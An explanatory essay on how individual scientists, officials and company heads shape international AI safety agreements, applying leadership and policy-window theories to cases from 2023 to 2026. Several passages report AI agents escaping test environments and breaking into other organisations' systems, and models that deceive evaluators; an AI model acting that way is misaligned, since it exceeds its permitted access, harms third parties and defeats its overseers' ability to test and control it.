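# How individual scientists and officials shape international AI safety agreements

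## Which agreements exist and who makes them

An international AI safety agreement is a text or arrangement, binding or not, in which governments or companies from more than one country, or companies that compete worldwide, accept common steps against serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Negotiators worry about harms such as large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Most of these agreements date from 2023 or later. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, trace the increase in government activity to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which showed people outside the field what general-purpose AI could do. They add that many initiatives since then rely on voluntary promises or broad principles.

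The definition excludes the European Union's AI Act of 2024 because the act is legislation that the EU imposes on anyone who sells AI there. It includes a joint promise by six American companies, although no foreign party signed, because those companies compete for customers worldwide. A treaty on AI and human rights is a borderline case. It counts here because states that join must keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, and because it is the first binding treaty on AI.

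AI safety agreements fall into three kinds, depending on who makes them. States make agreements with other states, sometimes by treaty but far more often by declaration, as 28 countries and the EU did at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Companies make agreements with governments, in which the companies promise to test and monitor their models and the government mostly provides the occasion and the publicity. Companies also make agreements with one another, which don't require a government to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research, began that way.

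The table lists the main examples. Three of the 2026 names use "super intelligence" (SI), which has been the US government's official term for AI in general since September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, caution that the term has only this broad meaning in government usage. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability.

| Date | Agreement | Parties | Legal force |
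|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments on testing and security | Companies with a government: seven US companies | None |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Companies with companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at the start | None; voluntary membership |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | States with states: the G7, with companies as the intended users | None; companies follow it by choice |
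| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | States with states: 28 countries and the EU | None; political declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Companies with governments: 16 companies at first | None; voluntary |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | States with states: 21 signatories by October 2026 | Binding on those that ratify, once in force; one ratification so far |
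| November 2024 | Statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | States with states: Presidents Biden and Xi | None; political statement |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | States with states: about 60 signatories, China among them, without the US or the UK | None; political declaration |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | States with states | None; political declaration |
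| September 2026 | US-China SI Dialogue and channel for reporting incidents | States with states | None; political agreement |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies with a government: six US companies | None; voluntary |
| November 2026 | Understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions that use SI | States with states: Presidents Trump and Xi | None; US officials reported it |

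### Why the risks cross borders and so few parties matter

An AI model is software, so its developer can offer it to customers in any country, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on suitable machines elsewhere. Some models also act as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves and, with an internet connection, can reach systems far from the laboratory that built them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed escapes from their own tests.

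Governments list similar dangers. After talks with Chinese officials in September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted shared protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents and for cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. China's guidance for developers, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves.

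Scholefield and colleagues list three reasons for acting internationally. Harm can spill across borders, anyone checking compliance has to follow AI hardware through a global supply chain, and if a government makes its own companies slow down for safety, rivals abroad gain customers and strategic advantage. Competition probably matters most for the politics, because a country can defend its own networks through domestic law but cannot use that law to stop an international race it is part of.

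Training the most capable general-purpose models takes large numbers of specialised chips, so only a few developers, called frontier AI companies, can do it. Most draft treaties therefore set a threshold for training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers above the threshold face evaluations, audits or a ban, while those below it are unaffected. The EU's AI Act presumes special risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds, which cover many more developers. Scholefield and colleagues found first thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

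Computation is an imperfect filter because its link with capability is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on computing policy, therefore argue that regulators should revise any threshold as often as every couple of months. The small group of companies that matter today may grow.

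The United States and China matter most to any agreement, because most of the leading developers are American and China is their main rival. All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American, and one of them, Nvidia, designs the chips the others want. The US government also decides which chips China may buy. In November 2026 the most advanced it allowed was Nvidia's second-tier H200, under licence, and Bessent attributed the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

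The United Nations, by contrast, gave every government an equal seat at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, but the governments did not have equal influence. A month earlier, the leaders of the G7 had met the heads of technology companies. Rebecca Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, described the image as a table for heads of state and technology executives "with the rest of the world looking on".

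### What a signature obliges a party to do

A state that endorses a declaration takes on no legal duty. It agrees to a description of the problem and perhaps to a plan to meet again. Other governments, journalists and its own officials can later quote the text back at it, but the only penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment. An understanding between leaders may be even looser, because there may be no joint text to quote. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how their November 2026 understanding on military AI would work in practice.

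Companies' voluntary commitments are usually more specific, such as a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to let an outsider check its safeguards. A company can also withdraw its promise or interpret it loosely. Under the White House Accord, for instance, each company agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the parties did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Trump called the accord morally binding.

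Treaties create law, but in stages that can take years. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the EU. Its members spent two years negotiating its AI convention with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported in May 2024. Governments could sign it from September 2024.

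Signing a treaty has a modest legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The full duties begin only after the state ratifies, which usually requires approval at home, and enough others have done the same. According to the legal site LexBlog, the AI convention requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

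The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification as of October 2026, that of the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. The EU's counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. Even if four more parties, three of them members, had ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

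Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two explanations for the delay. The procedural one is that ratification can require a vote in parliament, agreement between ministries and new domestic rules. The political one is that governments may prefer to keep their freedom, since once the treaty is in force its parties will meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how each carries it out. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law". The treaty has the form of binding law, but for now it works mainly as a signal, and signing it already brings governments some reputational benefit.

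Even if the convention enters into force, each party would choose how to deal with private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". Wade Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect.

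So far, legal form has thus been a poor guide to practical effect. A promise from a company that trains frontier models can change what its engineers do within weeks, though the company can reverse it almost as fast. A treaty is harder to leave, but it affects those engineers only if a state ratifies it, then writes and enforces its own rules.

### Who can commit and who can only persuade

A person commits a party to an agreement by signing for it, ratifying in its name or accepting a duty on its behalf. Most people who work on AI agreements do not have that power and can only persuade those who do.

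Ministers can commit a state, within limits. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, could set up the AI dialogue between their countries because they already led the trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported. They did not need legislative approval. Ministers have less power over treaties, which others at home must ratify.

Company heads can quickly commit their companies to an agreement. Dario Amodei signed the White House Accord for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google, while OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The obligation belongs to the company, not the signer. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia on 29 September 2026, and by 20 November Reuters was calling him its former chief executive.

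Officials who prepare a summit cannot commit any government. Before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister gave this work to Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomatic negotiator for the G7. People in this position sound out governments in advance and learn which words each will refuse, so that ministers arrive to a text they can accept. Conference chairs have similar influence because they control the order of business and often the draft. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue, but neither could bind any country. The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive system of AI governance, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported, but the call was not binding.

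Scientists persuade by stating what is known. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). This protects their independence, but it means that no government has to endorse what they write.

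An employee of an AI company can argue inside it, refuse a task, resign or speak in public, but cannot sign an agreement on its behalf. Outside evaluators test a company's models and safeguards. Amodei has proposed embedding some of them in companies, with access close to that of an employee while a model is still in training. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao stresses that this is a proposal, not current US regulation, and that Chinese rules don't give outside evaluators such a continuing role either. An evaluator's findings are only evidence unless the company or a state has agreed beforehand that a certain result will stop a model's development. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty of this kind, with government AI safety institutes that could order a pause.

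### How much room is there for one person?

Individual scientists and officials may seem to have very little influence on AI safety agreements, given the interests of states and firms. Governments sign what serves them, and companies promise what they can afford. Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A sceptic would add that any other treasury secretary, with the same president and the same worries about cyberattacks, would have reached much the same agreement with China.

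Interests rarely determine the whole outcome, though. Both governments wanted some protection against AI incidents, but that did not determine when they would start talking, or that the talks would be part of trade negotiations rather than defence talks, where different officials would have brought different fears.

An older case shows the extent and limits of one person's influence. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, raised the problem of weapons that select their own targets in a report. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate a later UN compact on digital technology, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the report led governments to take up the matter in arms control talks in Geneva, beginning in 2014. Heyns had no power to commit any state, and governments are still discussing those weapons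 without having agreed on a binding treaty.

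## Working out what kind of influence a person has

Heyns influenced governments by writing a report, whereas Bessent used his place in the US-China trade talks to open a dialogue on AI. Many political scientists who compare such people start from a model by Oran Young, an American scholar who studied how governments create shared rules for the Arctic and the environment. Young (1991) argued in *Political leadership and regime formation* that individual leaders were critical to the success or failure of such efforts, and that scholars understood their role poorly.

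### Young's model of bargaining and leadership

In international relations, a regime is a set of shared rules for one area of policy. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, also include principles, norms and procedures, and note that governments quite often take two decades or more to create a regime. The Council of Europe's AI convention is an attempt at one, while most declarations on AI are at best the beginnings of one.

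A dominant state can impose a regime, and some regimes develop without anybody planning them, but more often governments negotiate them through what Young calls institutional bargaining. The parties look for terms that all of them will accept, without knowing the full range of possible deals or what each would be worth. They also have trouble predicting how a rule will affect them over time, which the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan call a veil of uncertainty. A government negotiating an evaluation rule for AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, can't be sure whether any of its companies will pass that line in ten years. This uncertainty can make agreement easier, because a government that may end up on either side of a rule has a reason to want a fair one.

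Individuals also have a role because the parties to a negotiation have poor information. If the parties knew every possible deal and its value, they would only have to divide the gains, which negotiation scholars call distributive bargaining. In practice they must also search for terms that leave everyone better off (integrative bargaining), and somebody has to think of those terms. Levy and colleagues reject the picture of states haggling along a Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no party can gain unless another loses, because states usually don't know where that frontier is.

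Even a deal that would benefit everyone can fail, because each party may hold out for better terms or leave the burden to others. Young uses "leadership" to mean what individuals do to overcome these problems, and he distinguishes structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership.

A structural leader represents a party with material resources that the others want or fear, and turns those resources into bargaining leverage. *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance* (Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) lists military power, money, access to a large market and a state's own contribution to the problem as sources of structural power. The United States and China have structural power over climate agreements because they emit the most greenhouse gas. By the same reasoning, a frontier AI company has structural power over AI agreements, although Young wrote about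 people who act mainly for states. The leader must still find a way to use the resources. Morton (2017) writes in *Political Leadership and Global Governance* that a structural leader builds coalitions and keeps opponents from forming one that could block the deal.

Young and his co-authors do not tie structural leadership to one stage, but it seems to lose force after an agreement is signed, when governments have to carry out what they agreed. Levy and colleagues observe that on air pollution and deforestation, powerful states sometimes achieved more by helping weaker states build up their administrations than by threatening them.

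Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to frame the issue around what the parties could gain together, invent options and broker the final deal. Such leadership matters most at the stage that Levy and colleagues call institutional choice, which runs from the moment an issue becomes a priority to agreement on the terms. Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, was president of the UN conference that produced the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Singapore could not have forced the large maritime powers to accept anything, yet Morton reports that Koh generally gets the credit for drawing rival coalitions into a single package after nine years of negotiation. Liefferink and colleagues contrast Denmark, which had little effect as host of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, with France, which prepared the 2015 Paris Agreement very effectively. France was probably more skilful, but the largest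 emitters had also changed their positions in those six years.

An intellectual leader uses ideas to change how the parties understand a problem, and so which solutions they consider. Intellectual leadership matters most during agenda formation, before governments have settled what the problem is. Arvid Pardo, who represented newly independent Malta at the UN, argued that the deep seabed should be the "common heritage of mankind". The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and the Law of the Sea convention later included it. Ideas can take effect long after their author has left the negotiations, which makes this the hardest kind of leadership to observe. Young concedes that interested parties try to control which ideas spread, but he thinks ideas often have an effect of their own.

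Individuals without a government behind them have the most influence early in the process. *Leadership and Climate Talks* (2013) traces this pattern in the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Individuals set much of the early agenda while states were largely absent. Once states took over, the talks became mostly ordinary bargaining between them, and skilled officials could influence the outcome only by working with the important governments. AI may be following a similar course. In 2023 scientists and technology investors did much to decide what governments discussed, and by 2026 government officials such as Bessent and He Lifeng were negotiating.

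### How many kinds of leadership an agreement needs

Young thought that much of the work gets done through interaction between different types of leader, so one type alone is rarely enough. Hall (1994), in *International regime formation and leadership*, used government archives to test Young's ideas on two attempts to settle the future of Antarctica. The first, in the late 1940s and early 1950s, failed, while the second, in the late 1950s, produced the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Hall found that the first attempt had plenty of intellectual leadership but no structural leadership and little entrepreneurial leadership. The second reused many of the earlier ideas and added the other two kinds of leadership, which got the parties past the disputes that had stopped them from negotiating. Hall concluded that a regime needs all three kinds, but that having them does not guarantee success.

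This is good evidence because the continent and most of the claims were the same both times. But it is only one pair of attempts, and the second followed an international research programme in which scientists from rival countries had worked together in Antarctica. Levy and colleagues, including Young, doubt that searching for necessary conditions will get far, because governments reach similar regimes in quite different ways. Hall's result is safer to use as a checklist. A scientist with a persuasive proposal should ask who will bring the bargaining power and who will broker the deal.

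Scholars of domestic politics also recognise charismatic leadership, in which a person wins followers through force of personality and a vision. Young left it out because he saw no evidence that it mattered in bargaining over international institutions. Morton thinks a leader's sense of mission still matters somewhat. In AI, a famous scientist's charisma is more likely to sway journalists and the public than to sway a delegation with written instructions.

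### Policy entrepreneurs, norm entrepreneurs and brokers

John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied policymaking in Washington, popularised the term "policy entrepreneur" in a 1984 book. He used it for people who invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in a proposal in the hope of a later return. They may work in government, an interest group or a research organisation, and much of their work is preparing a proposal so that it is ready when a policy window opens.

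The term "policy entrepreneur" is easy to confuse with Young's entrepreneurial leadership. A policy entrepreneur wants a particular proposal to win, while an entrepreneurial leader wants the parties to agree and may not mind much what they agree on. Pardo was closer to a policy entrepreneur, and Koh, who had to satisfy every coalition at the conference, was an entrepreneurial leader. The two aims can conflict, because someone attached to a proposal may refuse the compromise that would bring in the last parties.

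A norm entrepreneur tries to change what people regard as proper behaviour. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states or doctors. One of its examples is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders that captured medical personnel should not be treated as spoils of war, and that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Their campaign led to the first Geneva Convention.

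Finnemore and Sikkink find that most successful campaigns of this kind have both entrepreneurs and an organisation from which they can act. Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross, and Heyns had his UN post. The entrepreneurs invent new ways of naming and describing a problem. Some deliberately break accepted rules to draw attention to it, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences. Entrepreneurs' actions are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause, though Finnemore and Sikkink add that many act on a new understanding of their own interests rather than against those interests.

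Norm entrepreneurs first have to persuade a critical mass of states, after which others tend to imitate. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it helps if the adopters include the states without which the norm would fail in its purpose. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64. The 2025 Paris summit statement received close to that number of endorsements, but the United States did not endorse it, and endorsing a declaration is less than adopting a norm.

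A broker connects people who would otherwise have no contact. *Network Brokerage*, a review of research on social networks, covers both brokers who use this position for private gain and those who serve a common goal. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gap between unconnected groups a structural hole. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, he argues that a person who spans one has a "vision advantage", because ideas familiar on one side may be new on the other.

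A broker may have no proposal or moral cause, and is no longer needed once the two sides talk directly. Matt Clifford told TIME in 2024 that the British government had no settled way of communicating with OpenAI or Anthropic in 2023. He worked for the government and knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, so he could connect them. By the end of the Bletchley summit, nine companies had agreed to let government institutes test their models before release. This gave officials direct contacts at the companies and probably reduced their need for a go-between.

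### Hard cases

A Nobel laureate in physics might want governments to ban AI systems that improve themselves, but know no ministers and sit on no advisory body. The prize is an intellectual resource because it makes people listen to the laureate's ideas. To be a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, the laureate would have to do more than issue a warning, spending months developing a workable proposal and persuading the people who might adopt it. The laureate is not a broker, because they have no contacts on either side. Public speeches might count as norm entrepreneurship, although Finnemore and Sikkink would expect them to achieve little without an organisation to carry the message to officials and the press.

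The laureate may still matter. Other people picked up the Antarctic ideas of the late 1940s and used them a decade later, when structural and entrepreneurial leaders were available. So finding someone to take up the proposal matters more for the laureate than becoming more famous, and one official who puts it into a negotiating brief would probably help more than another open letter.

A treasury secretary can have the opposite problem. Bessent managed a hedge fund before he took office and has no background in computer science. He can offer China something it wants, or withhold it, without that background, but he needs other people to tell him which terms matter. Without good advisers, he might trade away a technical detail because he doesn't see its importance. His influence is structural, but his ideas about AI come largely from other people, so an analyst who wants to know where the US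 position came from should look at his advisers and the officials who brief him.

A negotiator's structural power also depends on his government, and he can lose it as soon as the president disagrees with him. Elliot Richardson led the American delegation to the Law of the Sea conference with a superpower behind him, but he could not produce rules for seabed mining that the Reagan administration would accept, and the United States never joined the convention. Morton uses the seabed dispute as an example of the limits of structural power.

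The head of an AI company may both advocate for an agreement and be a party to it. Amodei acted as a policy entrepreneur when he proposed embedded evaluators, but his signature on the White House Accord committed a company with structural power of its own. Liefferink and colleagues point out that leaders in Young's sense mainly pursue a collective goal. A rival or sceptical official may ask whether Amodei qualifies, since a rule that suits Anthropic's way of working could burden its competitors more than Anthropic.

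A person can sincerely want a rule that also helps their company, so self-interest alone doesn't show what kind of influence they have. Liefferink and colleagues offer a better test for states, which also works for companies. They compare what an actor urges on others with what it does itself. A symbolic leader urges strict rules on others without following them, while a pusher does both. A constructive pusher keeps its own high standards whatever others do, and a conditional pusher keeps them only if others follow. A company head who says "we will slow down if our rivals do" is a conditional pusher. The offer need not be insincere, since a company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals.

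### Four questions for classifying a person

The hard cases suggest a procedure with four questions. The answers should describe one person at one date, because people's contacts and offices change.

- What does the person control? List what they could grant or withhold on their own authority, then what they could grant with one other person's consent. A long list points to structural leadership. If most items need a president's approval, the power is on loan.
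- Who takes their calls? Name people on each side of the negotiation who would answer within a day or two, and check whether those people already talk to one another. If they don't, the person is a broker. If they do, good contacts may still help an entrepreneurial leader, but the parties could manage without them.
- Whose ideas do they carry? Look for a proposal or phrase in the person's speeches and trace it back. Somebody who originated it, or gave it the form that others use, has an intellectual resource. Somebody who repeats it may be a useful carrier.
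- What do they lose by failing? A policy entrepreneur loses the time and reputation invested in a proposal. An official on assignment may lose only an assignment, and a company head may lose customers to a rival that refused to sign.

The answer to the last question also shows how far to trust a person's account of the negotiations. Someone with a lot at stake has more reason to exaggerate the prospects of a deal or their own part in it.

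The table applies the questions to four people. Clifford's entry describes him in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, and the other entries describe people in late 2026.

| Person | What they control | Who takes their calls | Whose ideas they carry | What they lose by failing | Main kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | No party's resources; the UN scientific panel, as co-chair | Governments that want scientific advice | His own and other researchers' | Scientific standing | Intellectual |
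| Matt Clifford | Summit preparation, for the prime minister | Heads of AI companies; the prime minister's office | Mostly other people's, adapted | The trust of both sides | Entrepreneurial, as a broker |
| Scott Bessent | US offers in the trade talks, with Trump's consent | He Lifeng and Trump | His government's | The president's confidence | Structural, on loan |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's models and promises | Officials who want its models tested | Partly his own | Market position; credibility as an advocate | Structural, for one company; also a policy entrepreneur |

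Some of these entries are debatable. Bengio is also a norm entrepreneur when he says publicly what governments ought to do, and the two roles can conflict. Governments consult an epistemic community, a network of experts with a shared view of a problem, partly because they believe its members are describing the evidence. The more a chair campaigns, the more easily a government can dismiss an unwelcome finding as political.

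Clifford also had some ideas of his own. He helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British body that later became the AI Safety Institute, and modelled it on the country's Vaccine Taskforce. Burt expects brokers to make this kind of transfer, carrying a solution from where people know it to where they don't.

### Does the classification depend on hindsight?

Skodvin and Andresen (2006), in *Leadership Revisited*, object that scholars define leadership too ambiguously to distinguish it from other negotiating behaviour, and that this ambiguity carries over into case studies. An analyst who already knows the outcome can then choose the label to fit it. Koh's patience and package deal look like entrepreneurial leadership because the conference ended in a treaty. If it had collapsed, historians might have called the same conduct ordinary diplomacy.

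The older evidence has this problem. Levy and colleagues write that one or more key individuals provided leadership in virtually every case of successful regime formation. That supports the importance of leadership only if failed negotiations had fewer such people, which a study of successes alone can't show. Morton examined failures as well as successes for a similar reason. Hall's case, a failed Antarctic attempt, is stronger evidence against any simple claim for leadership, because it had leaders too but lacked particular kinds of them.

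People are best classified by their resources, which an observer can list before anyone knows the result. For example, an observer could have recorded Clifford's contacts and the limits of his authority before the Bletchley summit began. Liefferink and colleagues similarly assess leadership by an actor's ambitions rather than by its effectiveness. Listing resources in advance also allows testable predictions. If Hall is right, a proposal with eminent scientists behind it but no structural leader should stall, and anyone could check this against the next few summits.

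One difficulty with listing resources is that the choice of what to list comes from past cases, most of which concern the environment. Having a resource also doesn't prove that its owner made a difference, since governments can often do the same work themselves, as the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik has argued about European treaties. People also leave resources unused. An observer in early 2026 could have seen from Bessent's role in the trade talks that he was able to raise AI with China, but not whether he would.

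## Choosing the moment

Dario Amodei had the same job and much the same contacts in June 2026 as in September, but his proposals got very different responses. In June he asked the US government to make safety tests compulsory for the most capable AI models, and by mid-September Congress was still divided and had not acted. On 12 September he called for a deliberate slowdown, which would cost the industry more, and the heads of his main rivals publicly backed him within nine hours. Much of the difference came from events between the two proposals, so an analyst looking only at his resources in June would not have predicted it. Political scientists usually explain such cases with Kingdon's model of policy windows.

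### Three streams and a window

For his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why officials ignore an issue for years and then treat it as urgent. He described three processes, which he called streams, that run at the same time and mostly independently of one another.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix. A rising statistic, the failure of an existing programme or a sudden "focusing event" such as an air crash can persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups circulate, criticise and combine proposals. Most proposals fail, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and consistent with the specialists' values. The politics stream consists of the public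 mood, pressure from organised groups, elections and changes of personnel. People in this stream mostly bargain, whereas specialists mostly try to persuade one another.

A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream makes decision-makers receptive. A new proposal rarely opens one by itself. Some windows come on a schedule, with a budget, an election or a summit, and others come without warning. Windows shut quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the matter, or they may try, fail and lose interest. A window can also close because the event drops out of the news, a sympathetic minister leaves, or nobody has a workable proposal ready.

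Before the window opens, a policy entrepreneur gives talks, publishes drafts and answers objections until the idea no longer sounds strange. Kingdon called this work "softening up". When the window opens, the entrepreneur has to join the three streams by presenting the proposal as the solution to the current problem, in a form that politicians can support. The entrepreneur may present the same proposal as the solution to several problems in turn. American supporters of federal money for mass transit presented it first as a way to reduce traffic jams, then pollution, and then energy use. After the window closes, the entrepreneur tries to protect whatever the parties agreed, or revises the proposal for next time.

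Kingdon studied one government, but an international agreement needs receptive officials in at least two capitals at the same time, which is much rarer. The enthusiasm of September 2026 was American, or at least Western. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that nobody in China was having a comparable moment of alarm.

### June and September compared

In June 2026, Amodei proposed in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a qualified outsider be required to test every model above a threshold of computing power (covered in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 10 June 2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He compared this to how regulators treat aircraft. Anthropic published draft legislation alongside the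 essay and promised money to support it.

He also said that a window was already open. He cited a public backlash against unregulated AI, the first signs of economic gains and disruption, and evidence of risk from Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed security specialists. He did not ask for a slowdown. He wrote that harsher measures might become necessary, but that he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that one of his co-founders had gone a little further that month, writing that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

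In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a statement the same month, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google.

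*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) lists other steps that summer. In July Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. In August OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Jon Benton left Anthropic around the end of the month and warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

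On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) called in *An Alien Mind* for stronger safeguards and for governments to coordinate. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting models to act on human values) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Indian Express's *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* notes that he did not call for an industry-wide slowdown, though he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reposted the essay and called it important.

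Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He was 27 and had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused the two companies of racing towards systems that improve themselves, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 125 million views (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees receive their first shares after six, so it was hard to argue that he was trying to raise the company's value. By the end of that week, with the midterm elections less than eight weeks away, members of Congress were urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

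In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting common limits among democratic countries, and finally holding talks with authoritarian governments. He published at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz records that Elon Musk, whose companies include the developer of the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, that Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and that Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

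### What Amodei did and what events did

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would attempt. He had caused neither, and the public audience came from Coxon's resignation, which was directed partly against Amodei's company. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the timing worked for these reasons and because two American companies were so far ahead that a slowdown looked less likely to hand the lead to China.

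Two of the three rivals had also begun to move before they read the essay. Hassabis had raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown in July. Altman told Fortune on 11 September, the day before Amodei published, that OpenAI would postpone its stock market flotation because it had too much safety work to do. He may have known what Amodei was about to publish, but companies don't make such decisions overnight. Musk is the most likely of the three to have been moved by the essay, but his reply was three words long. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

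Amodei's part was smaller, but it mattered. He used a phrase that more than a thousand employees across the industry had already signed on to, so supporters at rival companies did not have to adopt an Anthropic slogan. He asked for "pacing" and said he did not mean a halt. He also committed Anthropic to the first step, the embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. This let Altman make a matching promise the same day, which he could not have done if the plan had started with an act of Congress. Someone also had to go first and risk losing investors and customers.

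This difference in what he asked for also makes the two moments harder to compare. The June proposal depended on legislators, while the first step in September depended on company heads who could act on their own. Public agreement among four of them is quicker and easier to get than a law, and at the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was still proposing principles for legislation. So the record shows that the industry was readier to agree by September, but not that Congress was readier to legislate.

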